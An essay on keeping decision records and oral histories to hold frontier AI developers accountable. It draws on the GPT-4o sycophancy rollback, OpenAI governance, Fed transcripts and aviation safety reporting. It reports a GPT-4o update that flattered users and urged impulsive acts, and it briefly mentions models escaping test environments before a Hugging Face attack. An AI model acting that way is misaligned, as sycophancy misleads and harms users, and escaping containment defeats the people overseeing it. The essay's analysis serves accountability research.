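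The device file covers a product's whole history, from early design to later changes, and a government inspector can ask to see it. Its main weakness as a record of deliberation and dissent is that companies compile it to show they met the requirements. Neither version of the rule requires a company to record an argument that a reviewer made and lost. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a device has a fixed intended use and may stay the same for years, while a chatbot can change every few weeks.

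A frontier developer could combine the two forms. Staff would write a one-page record for each important choice about data, rewards, tests, incidents and release, with the added lines for the challenge and the reply. Each model would have a file listing its records in order and linking them to the test results. If a model needed forty records and each took an hour, the total would be one working week for one employee.

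### A decision record for the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any internal doubts. Later that week the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it volunteered that some of its testers had been uneasy. The table presents the second account as a decision record.

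| Field | What OpenAI has published | What is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the update to ChatGPT users, starting on 24 April and finishing on 25 April | The date of the decision |
| Evidence | Automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. No test for sycophancy was part of the launch process | Who supplied the results, the scores, the number of users |
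| Challenge | Some expert testers were concerned about tone and style, and some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Their names, their exact words, when they objected and to whom |
| Reply to the challenge | The positive signals from users outweighed the testers' subjective impressions | Who replied, and whether anyone did so in writing before the release |
| Decision-maker | "We" | Every name |
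| Alternatives | Withhold the update | Whether anyone suggested a longer trial or a release to fewer people |
| Could it be undone? | Yes. The full rollback took about 24 hours | Whether staff had agreed beforehand what would trigger a rollback |
| What happened afterwards | New hidden instructions late on 27 April, a rollback from 28 April, and promised changes to the review process | The effect on users in the meantime, and who checked that the changes were made |

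The account covers the evidence and the aftermath fairly well, and it describes the choice honestly. OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against its testers' impressions, relied on the numbers, and now says that was the wrong decision. The biggest gap is that the account does not identify who made the decision. An investigator could not use it to find out who read the testers' comments, and so could not tell whether that person understood them.

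Seven months later, the New York Times supplied some of the missing details. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that the version OpenAI released was called HH internally and that users in the trial were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too inclined to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the article does not identify who made the final decision.

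OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, or if the channel started as a general discussion of earlier versions. The dates of the messages would probably settle whether the testers named the problem before the release. If they did, the decision-maker overrode a specific warning. If they reported only a vague unease, the company has a better claim to have missed the problem, although it could still be at fault for having no test for it.

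A record of the release alone would also leave out the choices that made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If the people who chose to add the ratings and decided how much weight to give them had kept written records, an investigator could see whether anyone had asked what the changes would do in combination.

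The missing test is harder to document, because people rarely record what they haven't done. OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour for ChatGPT to avoid and was working on tests for it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. A release record should therefore list known risks that have no test and name the person who accepted each gap.

When OpenAI rolled back the update, it also had to decide which version to restore. OpenAI describes the restored version as having more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March, and report that OpenAI did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI therefore accepted some of the same fault in the version it restored,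 and the public has no record of who weighed the risk to users against the better coding.

### The review of Altman's removal

Investigators can also collect plenty of evidence and publish little of it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and the company decided to rehire him four days later. In December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board.

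In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings that was a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board acted within its discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

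OpenAI was thus more specific about what had not caused the dismissal than about what had. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the company did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the firing. Measured against the five questions, the summary names the board as the decision-maker but gives no individual votes. It refers to "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the board, but does not describe them. A reader therefore can't check the conclusion that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

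There may be no fuller document to release. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that WilmerHale briefed the committee orally and produced no written report. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, also reports that there was no written report. The firm's interview notes and the documents it collected may still exist, but a later investigator would have to reconstruct the reasoning from them. Committee members will remember the briefings differently, and some will have left the board.

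Much of what the public has learned since then came from other sources. eDiscovery Today reports that the investment firm Thrive paused a deal and suggested it would close only if Altman returned, which gave employees a financial reason to support him. It also reports that Altman worked with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to choose two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. If so, Altman helped choose members of the board that received the findings of the review into him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors later criticised Altman's honesty in court.

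Private notes have filled another gap. In 2019, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was working at OpenAI. He wanted its charter to require the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely. Tech Brew reports from Amodei's notes that this was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested that year, and that as the deal closed he found out Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. This is Amodei's own account, and he now runs a competitor to OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept a decision record with his objection and the reply to it, readers would not have to depend on his notes.

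The removal of a chief executive is a useful case for AI safety, even though it is a different kind of decision from the release of a model. OpenAI's rules let its board reverse release decisions, and the board will at some point have to explain how it used that power.

### What developers' own policies require

Most large developers have a policy on dangerous capabilities, which describes how they will test a model and what protections they will add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and finds that all of them include accountability. It uses the word to mean an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which is much weaker than Bovens's definition.

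Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends whether to release it. The company promises to document these reports and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them.

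The duty has gaps where an investigator would most want evidence. It covers the advisory group's reasoning, but the framework's rules on decision-making do not require the chief executive to write down why he rejects the group's advice. They also do not require the group to record a minority view, even though its chair can settle a question alone. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it can summarise or redact what it publishes.

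The GPT-4o update probably fell outside these rules. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, but not flattery, and it covers a minor update only if the model becomes unexpectedly more capable. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block the launch, but it did not promise to keep a record of objections.

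After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. In May, the company had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) says that the older framework remains the foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the newer document is weaker and that it omits, among other things, the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

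Anthropic's policy has been better on dissent in at least one respect, because it let directors read objections while there was still time to act on them. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether to go ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report behind it and any feedback from staff or outside experts. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, five versions later, as the latest. Each decision record should name the version in force that day, or an investigator may judge the decision by the wrong rules.

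Little is public about how boards use these powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. This is good evidence that the committee has some influence. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published when or why the committee used these powers, and that outsiders do not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

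OpenAI now wants documentation to start earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-backed argument about an activity's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Such documentation would meet the demand for records of choices made before release. However, the people who write a safety case are usually arguing that it is safe to continue, so a developer would also need to attach the strongest objections, preferably in the objectors' own words.

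### How to tell whether the forms are a ritual

The most serious objection to decision records is that staff will learn to write them to protect the people who sign them. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite research on organisations that adopt a procedure to look respectable and then carry on as before. For example, Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch Challenger left out the engineers' objections.

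To help show whether dissent affects its decisions, a developer could publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge, and how many it stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number that changed to be the most informative. Suppose a company records 200 decisions in a year, 60 of them are challenged, and none of the 60 changes. It is more likely that the objections made no difference than that every one was mistaken. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops can mean either that reviewers are alert or that the earlier work was poor.

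A company could improve its figures by inviting easy objections and accepting them, so an outside reviewer would need to read a sample of the changed decisions to see whether the changes were substantial, such as a delayed release, or minor, such as a reworded sentence. The reviewer could also start from the messages, as the METR and Redwood team did with the agents' board. The reviewer would take a random sample of objections from chat and email in the weeks before a release and check how many had reached the decision record. If most had not, the form would be failing to capture the actual debate.

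Other checks need only the records. The edit history shows whether staff wrote the challenge before or after the decision took effect. Identical paragraphs in ten consecutive records suggest that staff copied the text without considering each decision. The objector can also confirm that the summary of the objection is fair, or add a correction.

Each record should also state what result would show the decision was wrong, who will check for it, and on what date. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI might have committed to a rollback if more than a certain share of complaints in the first two days mentioned flattery. If the check date had passed without a follow-up entry, that would have been a sign that the record was only a formality.

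## Do people speak less frankly when a record is kept?

Comparing a company's decision records with its chats is useful only if staff write their doubts in the chats, and they may stop doing so. Suppose an engineer writes that a new model "could get someone killed", and the team settles the worry over the next two days. Years later, after an unrelated accident, a lawyer reads that one sentence to a jury. Other engineers hear about it and start raising their worries by phone. The company's files then contain test results and approvals but no doubts, so a reviewer would conclude that nobody was worried. This is more misleading than a visible gap in the files, which would at least show that something was missing. The model might also be less safe, because a doubt raised by phone reaches one colleague instead of the whole team.

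This objection is hard to test because there is usually no record of what people say when they think they aren't being recorded, but the US central bank accidentally created an exception.

### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. Staff did reuse the tapes, but only after typing up a nearly word-for-word transcript, which they kept. Most members learned this in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed gave way and now publishes each transcript after five years.

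Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their meetings were private with what they said afterwards. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member spoke against the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Members voiced disagreement less often after 1993, even after the researchers allowed for economic conditions and the Fed's own forecasts. The formal votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change, as one would expect if publicity caused the change in speech.

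The economy and the committee were also changing, which weakens a simple before-and-after comparison. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing members within the same meeting. They reasoned that newcomers have more to lose from looking foolish than people with long careers at the Fed. They quote a former regional bank president who said that a young colleague with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

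They measured speech in two ways. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that finds words which tend to occur together and sorts them into topics, 40 in this case. Each member's contribution to a meeting then becomes a set of percentages, such as 10% on inflation and 5% on trade. To find out which topics went with disagreement, they used 1,205 positions that Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, had coded by hand. (Meade later corrected the rates of disagreement in that article downwards, but reported that its conclusions still held.)

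The main calculation was a regression of this form:

speech = member's usual level + meeting's average + a × experience + b × experience after 1993

The number b measures how much the link between experience and speech changed once members knew about the transcripts. In the discussion of the economy, for example, b for the use of numbers was −0.21 per year of experience. This means a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about 4.2 per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, which is about half the pre-1993 average of 8.3.

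Hansen and colleagues analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the policy discussion they have to react to the chairman's proposal.

| Change after 1993 | Economy: all members | Economy: newcomers relative to veterans | Policy: all members | Policy: newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
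| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers used | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer speeches with more data, and in the policy discussion they argued less. Newcomers raised a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they covered fewer topics, stayed closer to their colleagues' topics, and used language associated with agreement in the researchers' model. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, nearly all these effects disappeared.

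The evidence on participation is stronger than the evidence on dissent. Newcomers' agreement rose only 3.5%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. The figures for all members are also less reliable than the comparison between newcomers and veterans, partly because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

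To judge the overall effect, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether the topics they raised turned up later in what others said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the lost frankness. The inference is reasonable, but colleagues can take up a topic without making a better decision, and the researchers do not claim that interest rate policy improved.

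*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to measure the quality of the advice directly. It uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to model how members weigh their private information, their policy leanings and their reputations. A recommendation counts as correct if it favours higher rates in a boom or lower rates in a recession. Disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among bank presidents. Yet the model implies that publishing the transcripts made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better advice in recessions and worse advice in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their usual leaning towards high or low rates. The result depends heavily on the model, but it seriously challenges the assumption that less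 open disagreement means worse decisions.

A record of only final decisions can leave out most of the disagreement behind them. In the same data, members' spoken recommendations differed from the committee's decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

Some of the disagreement may have moved outside the meetings. Calomiris (2020) writes that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements elsewhere, and that governors cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. The transcripts are probably not the main reason governors dissented so rarely, since votes were also public before 1993. Greenspan did visit governors individually before meetings, but these visits cannot explain the results in Hansen and colleagues' study, which became stronger when they left out the governors.

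The Bank of England has tried to keep both frank debate and a public record. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day, and on the second each member reads out a prepared explanation of their position. Since 2015 the bank has committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after a delay of eight years. Kevin Warsh, whose 2014 review led to this arrangement, became chair of the Fed in 2026 and has argued for recording only the final round there too. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) quotes former vice chair Donald Kohn, who agrees that the transcripts impeded discussion "to some extent" but says that members also prepared more. The political scientist Sarah Binder warned that people would become suspicious as soon as the Fed turned off the recorder. According to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*, a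 Fed review that covers the transcripts was due to make recommendations by the end of 2026.

The comparison with AI developers holds fairly well for junior staff, who also have to disagree with powerful people in front of their colleagues. It is weaker on the consequences, because central bankers aren't sued over interest rates and they know when their transcripts will be released. An engineer at a frontier developer can't tell whether a message will stay private or appear in court next year, so the effect on frankness could be larger.

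### Officials and ministers in Britain

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, anyone can ask a public body for its records, so officials cannot be sure what they write will stay private. Tony Blair, whose government passed the law, later complained that it made people cautious about recording difficult decisions.

*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) presents the first systematic evaluation of the law. The *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL* (2015) summarizes Robert Hazell's later description of the work to a government commission. Hazell separated the feared "chilling effect" into less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and a poorer official record. The researchers conducted about 120 interviews, in which ministers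 expressed a strong belief in the effect. Officials were calmer because they knew that any particular document was unlikely to be requested. Hazell found no strong evidence that the law itself caused a chill. Records had got worse, but staff cuts and the move to email could explain that.

Later evidence is less reassuring about senior politicians than about officials. *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025) still finds no chilling effect among officials, who told researchers that they would get into more trouble for having no record than for having one. But an inquiry into a failed energy scheme in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. During the pandemic, Vaughan Gething, then a Welsh minister, told a group chat that he was deleting its messages because a request could capture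 them.

Interviews are a weak way to find out whether people avoid writing things down, because few will admit it to a researcher. Worthy and Hazell worked on most of the British studies, so the studies do not independently confirm each other. Still, the difference between officials and ministers is plausible. Officials had a duty to keep records and expected trouble if they failed to. Ministers had more to lose personally from a disclosure, and often nobody checked their phones.

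### Google's deleted chats

Google is a closer comparison because it is a private company that expected lawsuits and, through Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. For years its chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over its app store. Google told the relevant employees to keep evidence, but it let each of them decide which chats to save and did not check.

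In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chat evidence out of the case, and ordered it to pay the other side's legal costs on the issue. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

The US Justice Department brought two further cases, over search and online advertising. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that Google had trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Mehta was taken aback by Google's efforts to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no penalty for the missing chats because Google had lost on the main question anyway. Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no penalty in the advertising case in 2025. She wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but that the other evidence was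 enough to decide the case.

These cases partly support the objection, because fear of lawsuits did change how people at Google wrote. But deleting chats did not give anyone outside the company a franker record, and later historians will have neither the chats nor a reliable account of them. Google was penalized for the deletion in Epic's case but hardly at all in the other two, so another company might decide that deleting messages is worth the risk.

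The rulings were about competition and don't establish how Google's AI researchers discuss safety. Even less is public about disappearing messages at other frontier developers. Each company could publish its deletion settings, including those for private messages and apps on employees' own phones, without revealing anything about its models.

### Legal protection for candid statements

Aviation and spaceflight investigators have dealt with the same fear by limiting what others can do with a candid statement.

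Cockpit voice recorders run throughout a flight, whether or not the pilots agree to it. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from releasing the audio, but the board publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. The aviation regulator cannot use the recording to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. A court can give the parties to a lawsuit limited access. These rules protect crews and their families from broadcasts of the crew's last words, and protect crews from routine surveillance by the regulator. However, the public cannot hear the tone of voice or the pauses, and has to trust the board's choice of what was relevant.

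The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, takes reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so the reports do not go straight to the agency that issues penalties. NASA removes names before adding reports to its public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The public gets many reports that nobody would otherwise have written, but cannot learn who made a mistake or at which airline. The database is therefore much better for finding hazards than for holding anyone responsible.

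The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia promised many witnesses confidentiality, as military safety investigations do, to protect NASA employees and contractors from being punished or sued over what they told it. As a result, outsiders could not read the interviews and check whether the board had used them fairly. This was tolerable because NASA's emails and meeting transcripts survived, and the board could quote those with names attached.

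A frontier developer cannot create the same protection on its own, because only a legislature or a court can exempt records from disclosure. The developer can promise not to fire an engineer for a candid note, but it can't stop a court from ordering the note's release. Sending every safety discussion through a lawyer is a poor substitute, since legal privilege covers legal advice and was not designed for engineering judgements.

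### Recording AI safety meetings

The evidence supports recording decisions in full but allowing some unrecorded discussion beforehand. A developer could copy the Bank of England by letting staff explore the risks of a release without being recorded, then holding a recorded round in which each person states a view and the reasons for it. Staff should still list who attended the unrecorded discussion, which test results they saw and which concerns came up, without saying who raised them. No decision should take effect until the recorded round is over.

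In that round, each person should also say which of their earlier concerns remain unanswered. At the Fed, final votes showed only about a third of the disagreement, and a recorded round in which people just say "I agree" would be no better. Junior staff should speak before the head of research. The Fed's newcomers became most cautious in the part of the meeting that Greenspan opened with a proposal, though nobody tested whether a different order would have helped.

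Incident response is different because staff cannot know in advance which calls will matter. Developers should record those calls by default, as airlines do in the cockpit, and restrict who can listen. They should also turn off automatic deletion for any chat about training, testing or releasing a model, including private messages.

Staff will keep using recorded channels only if avoiding them is riskier for their careers than writing something awkward. A developer could promise in writing never to discipline anyone for expressing an honest doubt, and could treat moving a safety decision to disappearing messages as serious misconduct, including for executives. An engineer who wrote that something "could get someone killed" would then be less likely to be disciplined than a manager who replied "call me" to avoid leaving a record.

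## What can interviews add to the documents?

When a manager answers a written concern with "call me", the call leaves no record, but an interviewer can later ask both people what they said. In oral history, an interviewer records a long conversation with someone about events they took part in, and a library or archive keeps the recording for others to use. Journalists and investigators also interview people, but they usually keep their notes private and publish only the parts they need.

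### How an oral history interview works

The Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) divides oral history work into preparation, interviewing, preservation and access. A historian might, for example, want to interview one of the on-call staff at OpenAI who, on 27 June 2026, advised that the test run didn't need to be stopped.

The historian first looks for an archive that can preserve the recording and enforce any agreement about it. The historian then reads the published reports on the incident and whatever messages and alerts are available, and drafts a list of themes and open-ended questions. For example, the historian would ask "What did you make of the alert?" rather than "Did you think the alert was minor?", because the second question suggests an answer and the first leaves room for one the historian did not expect.

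The historian and the engineer meet before recording anything so that the engineer can give informed consent. The historian explains the project's purpose, who will keep the interview, who may hear it and how people might use it. The National Park Service's *Oral History Resources Considering Legal and Ethical Issues* adds that speakers should know who is sponsoring the project, which would matter a great deal if the sponsor were OpenAI. The engineer may refuse to discuss some subjects, restrict access to the interview or, in certain circumstances, use a pseudonym. They put their agreement in writing before the interview begins.

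The recording opens with the names of the interviewer and the interviewee, the date, the place and the subject. The association wants interviewers to let people answer in their own style, but also to ask challenging questions and not accept superficial replies.

After the interview, the engineer reviews the recording or transcript and approves what the archive may release. The Oral History Association's *Statement on Ethics* (2025) strongly recommends this step and says it sets oral history apart from other methods. Review protects the speaker and catches errors, but it also lets the speaker remove awkward parts. For an interview about accountability, the archive should ask permission to keep the original recording and a list of the changes, even if both stay closed for years.

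Finally, the engineer signs a release form or deposit agreement, ideally after the interview, when they know what they have said. The form usually transfers copyright to the archive and can bar access to the interview for a set period (an embargo). An engineer who still works at OpenAI might ask for a ten-year embargo.

### What people remember and what they get wrong

Documents seldom mention an option that nobody formally proposed. Someone who worked on the restart of 7 July might recall that the team talked over lunch about waiting another week, then dropped the idea because one director would never have agreed. The approval might not name that director, so the interviewer would learn about the director's informal authority as well as the unrecorded option. Similarly, the commission on the Challenger accident needed testimony to learn which engineers had opposed the launch.

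Interviews can also recover what a phrase meant at the time. Some testers of the GPT-4o update said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Depending on the team, that could be a passing remark or the strongest objection a tester would put in writing. To find out which, an interviewer would have to ask several people who worked there, including some who received such comments.

People are less reliable about their own past reasoning. In the early 1960s the historian Thomas Kuhn interviewed the founders of quantum physics about their decades-old breakthroughs, and the results disappointed him. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) cites a historian's verdict that the physicists were not the best witnesses to their own past.

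Hindsight can alter people's accounts within a few years. In the mid-1970s, biologists publicly worried about the dangers of recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes between species. By 1979 some of them thought the risks were overstated, and said they had acted politically when they raised those worries but were now acting scientifically. The historian Charles Weiner told them that the public would see such statements as self-serving. Someone who first interviewed these biologists in 1979 would have heard only the revised version. AI researchers may revise their accounts in the same way once they know whether a feared accident has happened.

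Press coverage and company reports can also distort what people remember. An OpenAI engineer who has read the company's report on the Hugging Face incident may sincerely believe they remember details that they learned from it. Interviewers should therefore ask what the person has read, and get a first account before showing them anything.

### Checking a memory against dated documents

The physics historian Lillian Hoddeson distinguishes a speaker's "mask", their rehearsed account of events, from the "face" behind it. As Leber explains, Hoddeson recommends bringing documents into the interview to prompt memories that the rehearsed account leaves out.

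Staff moved the release forward in a chat thread. Suppose that five years after the release, the head of research tells an interviewer, "I had no idea the safety tests were unfinished." The interviewer lets them finish, then asks when they found out. They say after the launch. The interviewer then shows them the thread, which has the engineer's warning at 10:14 and the reply at 10:15 that the early results look fine.

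The claim can't be right as it stands, since the reply answers the warning. But the head of research may not be lying. When asked what "early results" meant, they explain that the team always treated a set of tests as finished once four-fifths of it had run. The interviewer can check this new information against threads from earlier releases. If the team used "finished" that way in those threads, the explanation becomes more plausible, although the engineer evidently used the word differently. Otherwise, it looks like an excuse. The interviewer should also ask the engineer what the team meant by "finished", without first repeating the explanation.

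The transcript should keep both answers and mark where the interviewer showed the head of research the thread. Readers can then distinguish what the head of research remembered unaided from what they worked out after seeing it.

Documents are sometimes wrong. Weiner's team filmed a public hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and found the city stenographers' transcript full of inaccuracies when they compared it with the film. Weiner told one of the speakers that this was why he wanted as many statements as possible on the record.

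### The MIT project on recombinant DNA

Weiner's project is the closest precedent for an oral history of frontier AI, because he interviewed people while they were still arguing about recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some recombinant DNA experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to end the pause and draw up safety rules. In 1976 Harvard's plan for a higher-security laboratory led to a public dispute in Cambridge, where the city council held hearings and temporarily banned the riskier experiments.

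Weiner had run the American Institute of Physics' history centre, where he interviewed nuclear physicists about events long past. He later wrote, "Why wait thirty or forty years to interview someone?" In November 1974 he heard the biologist David Baltimore tell colleagues at MIT that they were stuck between the self-interest of scientists and the public interest. A tape of that meeting started the collection.

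Between 1975 and 1979, Weiner, the communication scholar Rae Goodell and their team interviewed 122 people, including 36 of the 155 who attended Asilomar. They also collected about 5,000 documents, totaling some 36,000 pages, and recorded meetings and hearings as they happened. The National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities partly funded the work.

The team interviewed scientists who used the technique, officials who wrote the rules, activists who opposed the research, and journalists who covered it. Most interviews began with the speaker's family and training, then moved to how they first heard of the issue and how they judged the risks. Weiner wanted detailed first-hand testimony about what people had understood and done, and said that the interviews "were not opinion polls". He asked Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist who opposed the laboratory, who had known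 of the plans, when they knew, and when the internal meetings took place. An investigator of an AI release would ask much the same questions. The team transcribed and indexed the interviews, and the speakers approved them for use.

More than 80 people had used the collection by 1979, and it became a main source for the standard histories of the controversy. Weiner and Goodell also planned a book, but it never appeared. The MIT Libraries' *Oral history collection on the recombinant DNA controversy* now offers eight items online, including the council hearing and photographs from Asilomar, but none of the interviews. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists the hearing film among its materials for a classroom debate.

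Leber is more critical of the collection's influence. Weiner wanted to show that science and politics cannot be separated, and the Cambridge dispute suited that argument, so it took up a lot of space in the interviews. Historians who relied on them then presented Cambridge as a triumph of public participation. But Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began, and largely the same experts dominated the debate inside and outside the university. One of these historians, Sheldon Krimsky, had sat on the citizens' committee that assessed the plan, and reviewers accused him of bias.

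An interview project about AI could distort history in the same way. If it began with the Hugging Face incident, dozens of people would describe those two weeks in July, and later readers might take them for the turning point of 2026. A less dramatic decision about training rewards, which nobody thought to ask about, might have mattered more. Interviewers could reduce this risk by also asking about some decisions picked at random from a developer's files.

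Interviews from two periods are more useful than interviews from only one. Paul Berg, who led the call for a pause, looked back on the recombinant DNA controversy in a 1997 interview, published as Berg (2000), *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*. Comparing this interview with ones from the 1970s can show which doubts faded and which explanations came later.

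The comparison with AI is weaker on how openly interviewees can talk. Most of the scientists Weiner interviewed worked at universities or public institutes and could discuss their research fairly freely, while most staff at frontier developers have signed confidentiality agreements.

### The Belfast Project

Boston College's Belfast Project shows the risk of promising interviewees too much. From 2001 to 2006, its researchers interviewed people who had taken part in the Troubles, the long conflict in Northern Ireland. The interviewees included 26 people from the republican side, 14 from Protestant paramilitary groups and one from law enforcement, according to *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Lynch, 2012), the first of two appeal rulings on the tapes.

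The republican speakers risked prosecution, and the college told the court that the rules of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) also allowed death as a penalty for talking. To protect them, the project used codes instead of names. It kept the interviews in a locked room in Boston because its leaders thought only the United States was safe.

The college's librarian warned the project's director at the start that he could not guarantee the college could refuse a court order. The director's contract therefore required a promise of confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". But the form that speakers signed left out those words and said that access would be restricted until the speaker's death and that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

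In 2010 the director published a book based on interviews with two speakers who had since died. Journalists also revealed that Dolours Price, a living former IRA member, had given interviews and admitted a part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. US prosecutors subpoenaed the tapes in 2011, after the British authorities asked for them under a treaty on criminal investigations.

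A lower court ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews under the broader subpoena. On appeal, *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Torruella, 2013) cut the number to 11 because the others contained nothing relevant to McConville's death. Only two of one speaker's 42 interviews were relevant. The appeal protected most of the material, but the court repeated that breaking a promise of confidentiality is not in itself a reason to block a criminal subpoena.

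Poor labelling made matters worse. The college had put speaker R's code on the cover of an interview with speaker P, so the lower court included that interview in the order along with R's. The appeals court removed it.

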